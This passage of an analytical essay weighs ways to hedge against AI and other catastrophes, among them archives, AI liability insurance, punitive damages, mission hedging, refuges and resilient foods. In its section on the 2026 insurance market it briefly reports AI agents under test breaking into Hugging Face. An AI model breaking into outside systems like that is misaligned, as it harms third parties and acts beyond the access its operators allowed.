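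His most useful point for hedging is that the theorem doesn't take policy into account. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, he notes, those impacts are irrelevant to the choice of policy, however much they add to the expected loss. Likewise, the possibility that AI kills everyone adds enormously to the expected loss but doesn't make an archive that only survivors can read any more valuable. An argument from the dismal theorem can support a hedge only if the hedge helps in the worst cases, which is where most hedges help least.

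### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Some hedges have only a minute chance of working but would do immense good if they did. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a short dialogue about where that kind of reasoning can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. The argument that follows has three premises:

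1. Value has no upper limit. Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000.
2. No promise deserves a probability of exactly zero, and the probability does not shrink as fast as the promised reward grows.
3. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

Pascal at first resists the second premise. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal answers that such a large payment is much less likely than a small one. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal concedes a chance of one in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

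Many economists would reject the first premise and put a ceiling on utility. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, rejects the third and proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This fits how most people live, but it is hard to state precisely. A 1-in-1,000 catastrophe can be divided into a million variants, each with a chance of one in a billion. Someone who ignores every variant with a chance below one in a million would ignore the whole danger. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small probabilities either brings back verdicts like Pascal's or produces circular preferences.

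*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the view that for any tiny probability and any modest but certain good, some prize is large enough that gambling on it at that probability is better than taking the certain good. Wilkinson calls this view fanaticism and accepts it, though most people find it absurd. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on speculative physics, which has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy the bednets, but he distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

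Wilkinson's case for fanaticism does not assume expected value theory. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades. Someone could swap a sure benefit for one that is a thousand times larger and 1% less likely, and then repeat the swap. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of getting anything is one in 10 billion. To avoid that outcome, they must refuse some swap that looks just as good as the ones before it. Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

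Other philosophers have not found a fully satisfactory answer either. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that one must accept recklessness about long shots, excessive timidity, or rankings in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that preferences should not be circular.

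Most hedges can be judged without settling this. If the risk of collapse is 1%, the printed archive in the earlier example has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being used, and its benefit is an ordinary sum of money. If the risk of AI takeover is 5%, a measure with a 1% chance of making the AI spare humanity would save, on average, 1 in 2,000 of the people alive today, or about 4 million. The 1% may be far too high, but the calculation doesn't rely on astronomical values. Large refuges are a middle case because they mainly benefit future generations, but their chance of working isn't necessarily tiny.

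Messages to a later civilisation are much closer to Pascal's mugging. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of extinction without a lasting AI, a 10% chance that another technological species evolves, a 1% chance that it finds the message, a 10% chance that it can read it and a 1% chance that the message changes what it does. The product of these guesses is one in a billion. A cheap message might still be worth sending, but the argument for it has to rest on the value of a whole civilisation. Brain preservation is an ordinary gamble for someone who gives revival a few percent, but someone who gives it one in a trillion and points to millions of years of extra life is reasoning as Pascal did.

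A cause is not a Pascal's mugging merely because each person's contribution is small. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such causes with voting, where one ballot will almost certainly change nothing but the election still matters. Someone who gives $100 to a $200 million archive is in a similar position. But the comparison can be taken too far. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues for a free pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny influence of everyday actions on it. One check is to count only the benefits to people now alive. If a hedge is still worth its cost, the case for it doesn't depend on this contested reasoning.

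### Hedges that might do harm

Some hedges could make a catastrophe worse, whereas those considered so far risked only wasted money. An archive, for instance, could give survivors dangerous technology before they could manage it. Suppose an archive has a 90% chance of saving 0.1% of the loss and a 10% chance of adding 1% to it. On average, it would add 0.01% to the loss. Such an archive has no break-even probability, because a higher risk of collapse makes it a worse purchase.

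In that case, better estimates of p don't help, and the money is better spent on finding and removing the parts of the hedge that could do the damage. But if we are completely ignorant, with no more reason to expect a message to guide its readers than to mislead them, the two possibilities cancel out and only the cost remains.

A hedge can do harm before any catastrophe occurs if it makes people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. The best evidence for it comes from conventional insurance. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to insurance plans in the 1970s, those who had to pay most of their own bills spent about 30% less on care than those with free care. This shows that insurance affects how much people claim, but not that it leads them to take more risks. The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is a closer parallel. Because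 the federal government insured deposits, insolvent lenders could keep attracting them, and many put the money into risky property deals. The owners kept any profits and left most of the losses to taxpayers. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether shelters or archives make AI developers less careful.

### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can backfire even if nobody becomes careless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so handing it over turns a few broken bones into a probable death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

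1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. If an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a late one 100, safety work that prevents the early failure is a mistake unless it has a better than 90% chance of preventing the late one too. Cappelen and colleagues think safety will never get that good, because it depends on fallible people and institutions and requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage at random. These are fair reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they don't show how soon a failure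 will come or how much worse a late one would be. If a late failure would do 20 units of damage, the required chance drops to 50%.

In a footnote, they acknowledge a limit to the second premise. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. Similarly, if an AI's first serious failure would kill everyone whenever it happened, postponing it would not make it worse and would give people more years to live. They respond that AI could do worse than kill us, for example by torturing people forever.

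The focus on the first failure is also questionable, and they give a counterexample themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is plainly right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They doubt that AI resembles this case, because later disasters are not certain and an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them. That may be true, but their conclusion then depends on how much people learn from small disasters.

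The argument largely doesn't apply to hedges, which correspond to the nets and cushions under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues call these mitigation, and they accept ordinary mitigation unless it encourages faster development of powerful AI. They expect it to do little against a final catastrophe, because widespread damage is harder to undo than to cause. They also warn that mitigation could change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. Storing books in a vault seems unlikely to change the timing of failures, but a measure that made AI systems seem friendlier might, if it led companies to deploy them sooner.

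The remaining issue is the effect on developers' incentives. A small, partial hedge barely changes them, because a company that would be ruined by a catastrophe is still ruined if 0.1% of the world's loss is saved, and its rivals are as close behind as before. But even a slight change in incentives could cancel the archive's benefit, since that would take only a rise in risk from 10% to 10.01% in the earlier example. Developers would cause that rise if the archive also cut their own expected loss by 0.1% and they accepted a 1% relative increase in risk for every 1% fall in that loss. If they respond a tenth as strongly, the archive keeps nine-tenths of its value.

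The reply is stronger if it accounts for whose loss the hedge reduces. A public archive does almost nothing for a company's owners, who would lose their business and probably their lives in the collapse, so it gives them almost no reason to take more risk. A private bunker for the company's leaders, by contrast, might halve their expected loss while saving almost nothing for everyone else. Even with the weaker response, a 10% risk would then rise to 10.5%, and the added danger would be fifty times what the archive is worth.

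## Financial insurance and why it stops short of the worst cases

Insurance makes a large loss bearable for one customer by spreading it over many others. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 0.1% chance a year of a fire that does $300,000 of damage. The insurer can expect about ten fires a year and $3 million in claims, so a premium of $300 per household covers the claims in an average year, but not staff, reserves or profit. If the fires are independent, the total doesn't vary much from year to year. An insurer with $6 million available could pay for 20 fires, and more than 20 would occur only about once in 600 years.

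Now suppose all the houses share a single cause of fire, so either every house burns or none does, and the chance of fire is still 0.1% a year. The expected loss is still $3 million a year, but if the fire happens, the insurer owes $3 billion and its $6 million covers 0.2% of that. Signing up more households doesn't help, because each one pays in $300 and adds $300,000 to what the insurer would owe.

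### Which AI losses insurers can cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that make a risk easier to insure: there are many independent and similar exposures; losses are accidental; each loss has a definite time, place, amount and cause; the chance of loss can be calculated; and customers can afford the premium. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, and many of his co-authors work for insurers and brokers. Their optimism about future sales therefore deserves some skepticism, but their account of what insurers can't cover is more credible because it runs against their interest.

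AI strains most of the five conditions. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company but not a failure that hits every user of a popular model. Loss records also go out of date quickly. The length of task that an AI agent can complete without help doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve much weaker systems. Some losses would also be deliberate rather than accidental, such as those from a terrorist's use of AI.

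Private insurance is also limited by the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none above that. They cite estimates, in 2026 dollars, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion. The $100 trillion collapse in the archive example is 2,000 times the $50 billion threshold.

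No institution can insure against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or receive one. Survivors of a collapse would still have valid policies, but a payout can only buy what other people produce, and with industry gone there would be little to buy. Insurance works when most of the economy is still running, for instance after a cyberattack shuts down hospitals or a faulty AI agent corrupts a bank's records.

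Insurance can reduce the total loss from a disaster as well as share it out, provided cover stays in place. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover that many loans required. Major construction projects stopped and airlines stayed on the ground until the federal government stepped in. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew in the same way. That figure relies on an analogy with scenarios for large cyberattacks, but continued cover does let undamaged businesses keep working.

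### The American nuclear scheme

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. There were few plants and hardly any loss history, and an accident could cause enormous damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines liability insurance (cover for harm the policyholder does to others) with a pool funded by the whole industry. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

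| Part of the damage | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The first $500 million | Private insurers, under the plant's own policy | $500 million per site |
| The next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | About $158 million per reactor |
| A 5% surcharge, if needed | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

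In a $10 billion nuclear accident, the plant's insurers would pay $500 million, and reactor owners would pay $100 million for each reactor they own, including reactors hundreds of miles from the accident. Victims might have to wait for the money, because the law limits the owners' payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. The last instalment would arrive in the fifth year.

The private policy is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for its $500 million of cover. At that rate, premiums would take about 450 years to add up to one full payout. No accident has done more damage to the public than the plant's own policy could pay for, so the industry pool is untested. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million. The Congressional Research Service compares the pool with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three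 reactors released radiation and damages to the public passed $90 billion, according to media reports. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

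*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes much the same scheme for developers of the most advanced AI. The developer alone in the supply chain would be liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it was at fault, and the law would cap its liability and require it to carry insurance. The cap need not favor the industry, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the cap is well above the developer's assets and insurance is compulsory, the developer has reason to take more of the damage into account than before. Trout also suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for losses they may think unlikely. He suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less AI work rather than take more care.

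The nuclear pool would be hard to copy for AI because it draws on 95 reactors, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Five developers would each owe $3 billion to a $15 billion pool, or $40 billion to a $200 billion pool. Reactor owners can also keep selling electricity after someone else's plant melts down, whereas an AI disaster might wipe out every developer's revenue and share price at once, causing the pool itself to fail. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that the parties might dispute what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind of incident needs. The European scheme it describes, under the Paris Convention, combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national level and €300 million from member states jointly, which is far less than the AI losses in question.

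In a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance makes customers safer despite moral hazard. He recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, encourages developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), and bars them from insuring through their own subsidiaries. His model is the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, when operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. According to Trout's earlier paper, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. But the plants also had a government regulator, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurance. Critics of the approach cite cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers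 to tick boxes and hide information.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and receive above-market interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money goes to pay claims. Payment doesn't depend on the insurer's solvency, because the money is already in the trust, but such capital is expensive, and Trout and colleagues put its share of the cyber insurance market at only about 0.5%. Some people hope to use the price of an AI bond to gauge what investors think of the risk. This could work for a $20 billion accident, but it would reveal very little about extinction, because investors who lost their money only if everyone died would lose nothing they could still use.

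### Charging developers before the catastrophe

Ordinary liability stops deterring further harm once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a company. In an article for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to prevent an even higher death toll.

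Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore wants courts to charge for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the harm is small enough to compensate. Suppose a developer releases a poorly tested system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage and a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer faces an expected charge of $1 billion before release, equal to the expected damage from the catastrophe. These figures are invented, and a real court would have to estimate them. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right punitive award would be $1 billion.

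A developer could also escape most of the charge without making anyone much safer. A filter that cut the chance of the small accident from 10% to 1% but left the catastrophic risk unchanged would reduce the expected charge to $100 million. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this problem and proposes that the formula give heavy weight to how much reducing the small harm also reduces the uninsurable one.

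Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's plan. The plan would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that correlate with the uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts would make erratic estimates. And developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Other critics think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central policy problem. According to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026), his framework now also includes compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

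Trout proposes that the government charge a fee for every training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on a regular survey in which experts, including the developers, estimate the chance of various disasters. To encourage honesty, the survey would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would support safety research, with larger public contributions to projects that many developers chose to fund.

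Basing Trout's fee on expert estimates is more predictable than waiting for a suitable accident and a lawsuit, but the system for paying the experts encourages honesty only if they expect most others to be honest. It also doesn't check whether honest estimates are accurate. If the experts put the risk at 1% when it is 0.1%, the fee is ten times too high. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that governments couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either. In the worst cases, then, his fee and Weil's damages serve as prevention rather than as hedges.

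### The market in late 2026

So far, insurers have mainly tried to limit their exposure. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, cites an Aon estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that policies neither include nor exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies, while a narrower version removes only coverage for advertising injury. The insurer Berkley goes further and has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim that arises from anyone's use or development of AI. National Law Review's *The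 AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies that protect company directors.

Cyber insurance is a partial exception. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a law firm that advises on insurance disputes, finds that AI exclusions are not yet common in cyber policies. A victim of such an attack might well recover the cost of repairs and lost business. The company whose agents did the damage is less likely to be covered, because its cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on others.

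Some firms do sell dedicated AI policies. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times report, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says that developers want billions of dollars of cover and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The broker Marsh has told insurers that AI exclusions would be a backward step. But Testudo benefits from a shortage of cover, and Marsh makes money by arranging policies. The $50 million limit is stronger evidence than either statement because it shows how much of its own money a large reinsurer will risk.

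Compulsory insurance for leading AI developers is still only a proposal, made by both Trout and Weil. The technology companies' recent agreement with the White House on internal controls is voluntary. David Sacks, a member of the new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could help enforce it by refusing to cover directors in certain cases where staff had reported a safety problem internally. That might worry executives, but it would not provide money for victims.

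### Holding AI shares

A donor who can't buy insurance against AI risk can still use mission hedging, which means investing so as to have more money if the risk grows. The donor buys shares in AI companies, expecting their price to rise if AI advances quickly, which is also when spending on safety may do the most good. Mission hedging is a way to fund prevention or other hedges rather than a separate form of protection.

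Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. It can buy AI shares or a safe bond with the same average return. The last column shows how much good each dollar does when it is spent, in arbitrary units. All the figures are invented.

| State of the world | Fund if invested in AI shares | Fund if invested in the bond | Good done per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
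| Fast progress | $200 million | $125 million | 4 |
| Slow progress | $50 million | $125 million | 1 |

Both investments yield $125 million on average, but the shares do an average of 425 million units of good, 36% more than the bond's 312.5 million, because they pay out most of their money when each dollar does the most good.

The result reverses if progress is so fast that new funds arrive too late for researchers to use them. A dollar might then do only 0.5 units of good in the fast state, in which case the bond would do 93.75 million units and the shares 75 million. The hedge also works only if the shares rise before the catastrophe and the foundation sells them and spends the proceeds in time. A serious accident or a collapse in investor confidence could make share prices fall just as the risk became obvious. The biggest gains might also go to private companies whose shares the foundation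 can't buy.

Another objection is that the investment supports the companies whose work the donor fears. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, and a small purchase barely affects its ability to raise money. A large stake in a new funding round, however, could speed up development. A foundation that gets richer when AI companies do well also has a conflict of interest, and may become reluctant to criticise them or support rules that would lower their value.

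### Saving when there may be no later

Mission hedging assumes that money will still be useful when it arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, consider what happens to saving when people doubt that. People save because they expect to spend the money later, and a chance of extinction makes that less likely. They would rather spend now, so borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade them to lend. A standard approximation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

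r ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. A 2% annual chance of extinction raises it to 5%. If AI instead goes well and growth reaches 10%, the rate is 11%, because people who expect to be rich also see less reason to save.

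Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The inference depends on people acting on their fears, but anyone who might survive has a reason not to spend everything. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds a reason to save more. In his model, richer households control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers, so people compete to build up wealth before it arrives. This competition also raises interest rates, so high rates alone wouldn't show that savers expected to die.

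Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of a survivable collapse makes saving more valuable. With γ equal to 1, a 1% chance of extinction reduces the value of saving by 1%, while a 1% chance of a collapse that cuts the saver's consumption to a tenth raises it by 9%, because each unit of consumption would then be worth ten times as much. This increase depends on the savings surviving the collapse and still being able to buy something, which is more likely for stored grain than for a bank deposit or a share in an AI company.

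## Refuges and spare capacity

Stored grain would keep survivors alive for a season or two, but rebuilding an industrial society also requires a way to keep producing food, enough people to sustain a healthy population, tools and the skills to use them, and some working wells, roads or power stations. Most proposals protect only some of these.

A refuge might need surprisingly few people. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, and another advocate's point that fewer than 100 founders first settled the Americas and Polynesia. Recovery would be slow, though. A group of 100 growing by 1% a year would take about 1,800 years to reach 8 billion, and at 0.1% a year about 18,000.

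A refuge of a hundred people couldn't run a steel mill. Hanson expects them to start with hunting and gathering, turn to farming once there are enough of them, and return to industry much later. He therefore suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and the tools they find useful. That makes sense if nobody else is alive, but Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would live through a social collapse, which today means over 800,000 survivors. Most houses, farms and mines would also remain. Finding one another and sharing food without fighting might be harder for the survivors than coping with a shortage of people or buildings.

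### Bunkers, submarines and islands

Some places already work as refuges, although nobody built them to restart civilisation. When Beckstead wrote, Switzerland had about 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population of 7.6 million and a million more people, and food for four and a half months. One American company was selling places in shelters for 1,000 people with a year's food. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry and rarely meet outsiders who could infect them. An American nuclear submarine carries over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. But submarine crews have been almost entirely male, as were the planned occupants in the original design of Mount Weather, a bunker for the US government.

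A purpose-built refuge would try to fix such problems. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose that the ideal refuge would be completely independent of the Earth's surface. People would live there all the time, because a catastrophe might leave no time to get inside, and the refuge would be secret so that desperate outsiders didn't overrun it. The occupants could eat stored food, grow crops under lamps or make food chemically. But stores take up space, crops may need some contact with the surface, and chemical food might be unpleasant to live on.

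An underground refuge also has to get rid of its own heat. Rock warms by roughly 25°C per kilometre of depth, so the rock around a bunker more than a kilometre down could be at 40°C or above. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) gives this as one reason to prefer submarines, which are surrounded by cold water and can also make oxygen and fresh water from the sea. The table gives the paper's estimates.

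| Option | People | Time independent of the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines with extra supplies and more women in the crew | About 1,000 in up to ten vessels | 4 months | $1 million to $100 million |
| One retired submarine, converted | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine built as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| One very large "Ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
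| A fleet of about ten refuge submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| The same fleet, with a port island for each vessel | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

Turchin and Green call these assessments preliminary, and the prices are clearly rough. The fleet is priced at five times the cost of ten $2 billion submarines, and elsewhere they say the Ark might cost $100 billion. The first row is the best bargain because navies already pay for the vessels and would only have to add seeds, books, tools and a different mix of crew.

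The larger options cost far more than saving the crew's own lives is worth. By the earlier calculation for a refuge, saving 200 people in a converted submarine is worth about $44 million, against a cost of about $1 billion. The chance that their descendants rebuild would have to justify the rest of the cost.

Islands offer much more space for the same money. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green argue that because the Earth has so many islands in such different conditions, at least one is more likely to escape any particular disaster. They suggest using an island as the base for a submarine, with bunkers and a long-lasting data store on land. The submarine would protect people through the worst months, and the island would give them soil to farm afterwards. An inhabited island already has farms and a working society, but ships and aircraft can bring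 in disease.

### How often a refuge would decide the outcome

According to Beckstead, a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they help civilisation recover when the people outside could not have done so without them. He reviewed the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found few that met the second and third conditions.

Some catastrophes are too destructive for a refuge to help. His "overkill" group includes runaway AI, which he expects could easily destroy any survivors. Others, such as earthquakes, are too small, and a third group damages the environment for so long that a few years in a bunker would not be enough. Most of the rest would leave many survivors elsewhere. He found only two cases in which a refuge might plausibly hold the last people alive: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and bombs designed to spread radioactive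 cobalt around the world. He considers the bombs very unlikely, and even the pandemic would have to reach all the isolated peoples, which would take a special effort. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations living in different conditions would fail to survive and adapt.

Turchin and Green reply that survival alone may not be enough. Thousands of people might survive the disaster but still die out because they are isolated, injured and unprepared. A small, trained group with supplies could gather them and start rebuilding, although after a pandemic each meeting would risk infection. Beckstead accepts part of this argument. A refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but it might be the only place with food, tools, skilled people and a working organisation together. He also thinks the occupants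 might be the only survivors able to rebuild advanced technology, if that depends on a scientific culture that isolated peoples don't share.

These replies give reasons to value a refuge more highly, but they don't show how often it would matter. Suppose the risk of a survivable collapse is 1%, and a $1 billion refuge would allow recovery in one out of 500 collapses that would otherwise be permanent. The refuge then lowers the chance of permanent failure by 0.002 percentage points. If it would allow recovery in one out of 50, the reduction is 0.02 percentage points. No one has data that would show which estimate is closer.

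Beckstead guesses that the money would do more good elsewhere. He suggests ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, wider stocks of the food, skills and equipment needed for reconstruction, and tests of ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster.

### Food without sunlight

Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block sunlight for five to ten years, but the world stores only about half a year's food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that five years without sun would kill about 90% of the people who survived the war. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now.

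Resilient foods are foods that people could keep producing with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some edible bacteria feed on natural gas. Seaweed and simple greenhouses in the tropics could use whatever light remained. Most of these methods need working industry, which a distant war might leave intact.

Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparing such foods with funding safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people. For food, their model multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster by the number of years the preparations stay useful, the share of humanity's long-term potential the disaster would destroy, and the share of that loss the preparations would prevent. It then divides the result by the cost. Because the inputs are unknown, a program drew each one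 at random from a range of plausible values and repeated the calculation 32,000 times.

The model has two versions. One relies partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's four authors. Their average inputs differ widely.

| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
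| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by more preparation | 30% | 20% |
| Share of long-term potential lost if world harvests fall by 10% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Cost of the preparations | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first four averages shows roughly how the model works. By this calculation, preparation for nuclear war preserves about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential in the survey version and about 0.5% in Sandberg's version.

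The AI half of the comparison starts from an expected 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive. It assumes that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes and that one researcher's career costs $6 million. It covers AI safety spending beyond the first $3 billion, whereas people had spent under $1 million directly on resilient foods. Both halves assume diminishing returns, so this gap gives food a large advantage at the start.

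That advantage shrinks as the food budget grows. For the next dollar, the survey version gives a 98% probability that resilient foods are a better use of the money than AI safety, and Sandberg's version gives 99%. For the 100 millionth dollar, the probabilities fall to 84% and 93%. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when the researchers set three inputs in the survey version to pessimistic values at once, or five in Sandberg's.

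These percentages measure only how often food wins within the model, and the model's key inputs are opinions. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Four of the eight were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes resilient foods, and two co-wrote the paper. The survey's estimate of lasting harm differs most from Sandberg's for a 10% fall in harvests, where it is over 400 times as large. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these biases and say that uncertainty about the far future, which the model leaves out, is greater than the uncertainty it includes.

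The paper is also one of the few to estimate the size of moral hazard. When scientists first warned of nuclear winter, the expected death toll of a nuclear war rose about tenfold. Arsenals then shrank by about 20%, which may have reduced the damage they could do by 10%. If a backup food supply made countries less afraid of nuclear war, the same ratio suggests that larger arsenals would cancel about 1% of its benefit. This inference is very loose, since arsenals may also have shrunk because the Soviet Union was running out of money, but it suggests that moral hazard is a small problem for backup food.

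Three reviewers assessed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* in 2023 for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, and gave it 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. In *Evaluation 1*, Alex Bates (2023), who gave the lowest score, objected that comparing food only with AI safety could make a mediocre project look excellent if the case for AI safety was poor, and that Sandberg's version was really a survey of one person. Most seriously, Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war, given that someone would have to spread the knowledge and deliver the food through damaged supply chains. In a reply published with the evaluations, the researchers agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs.

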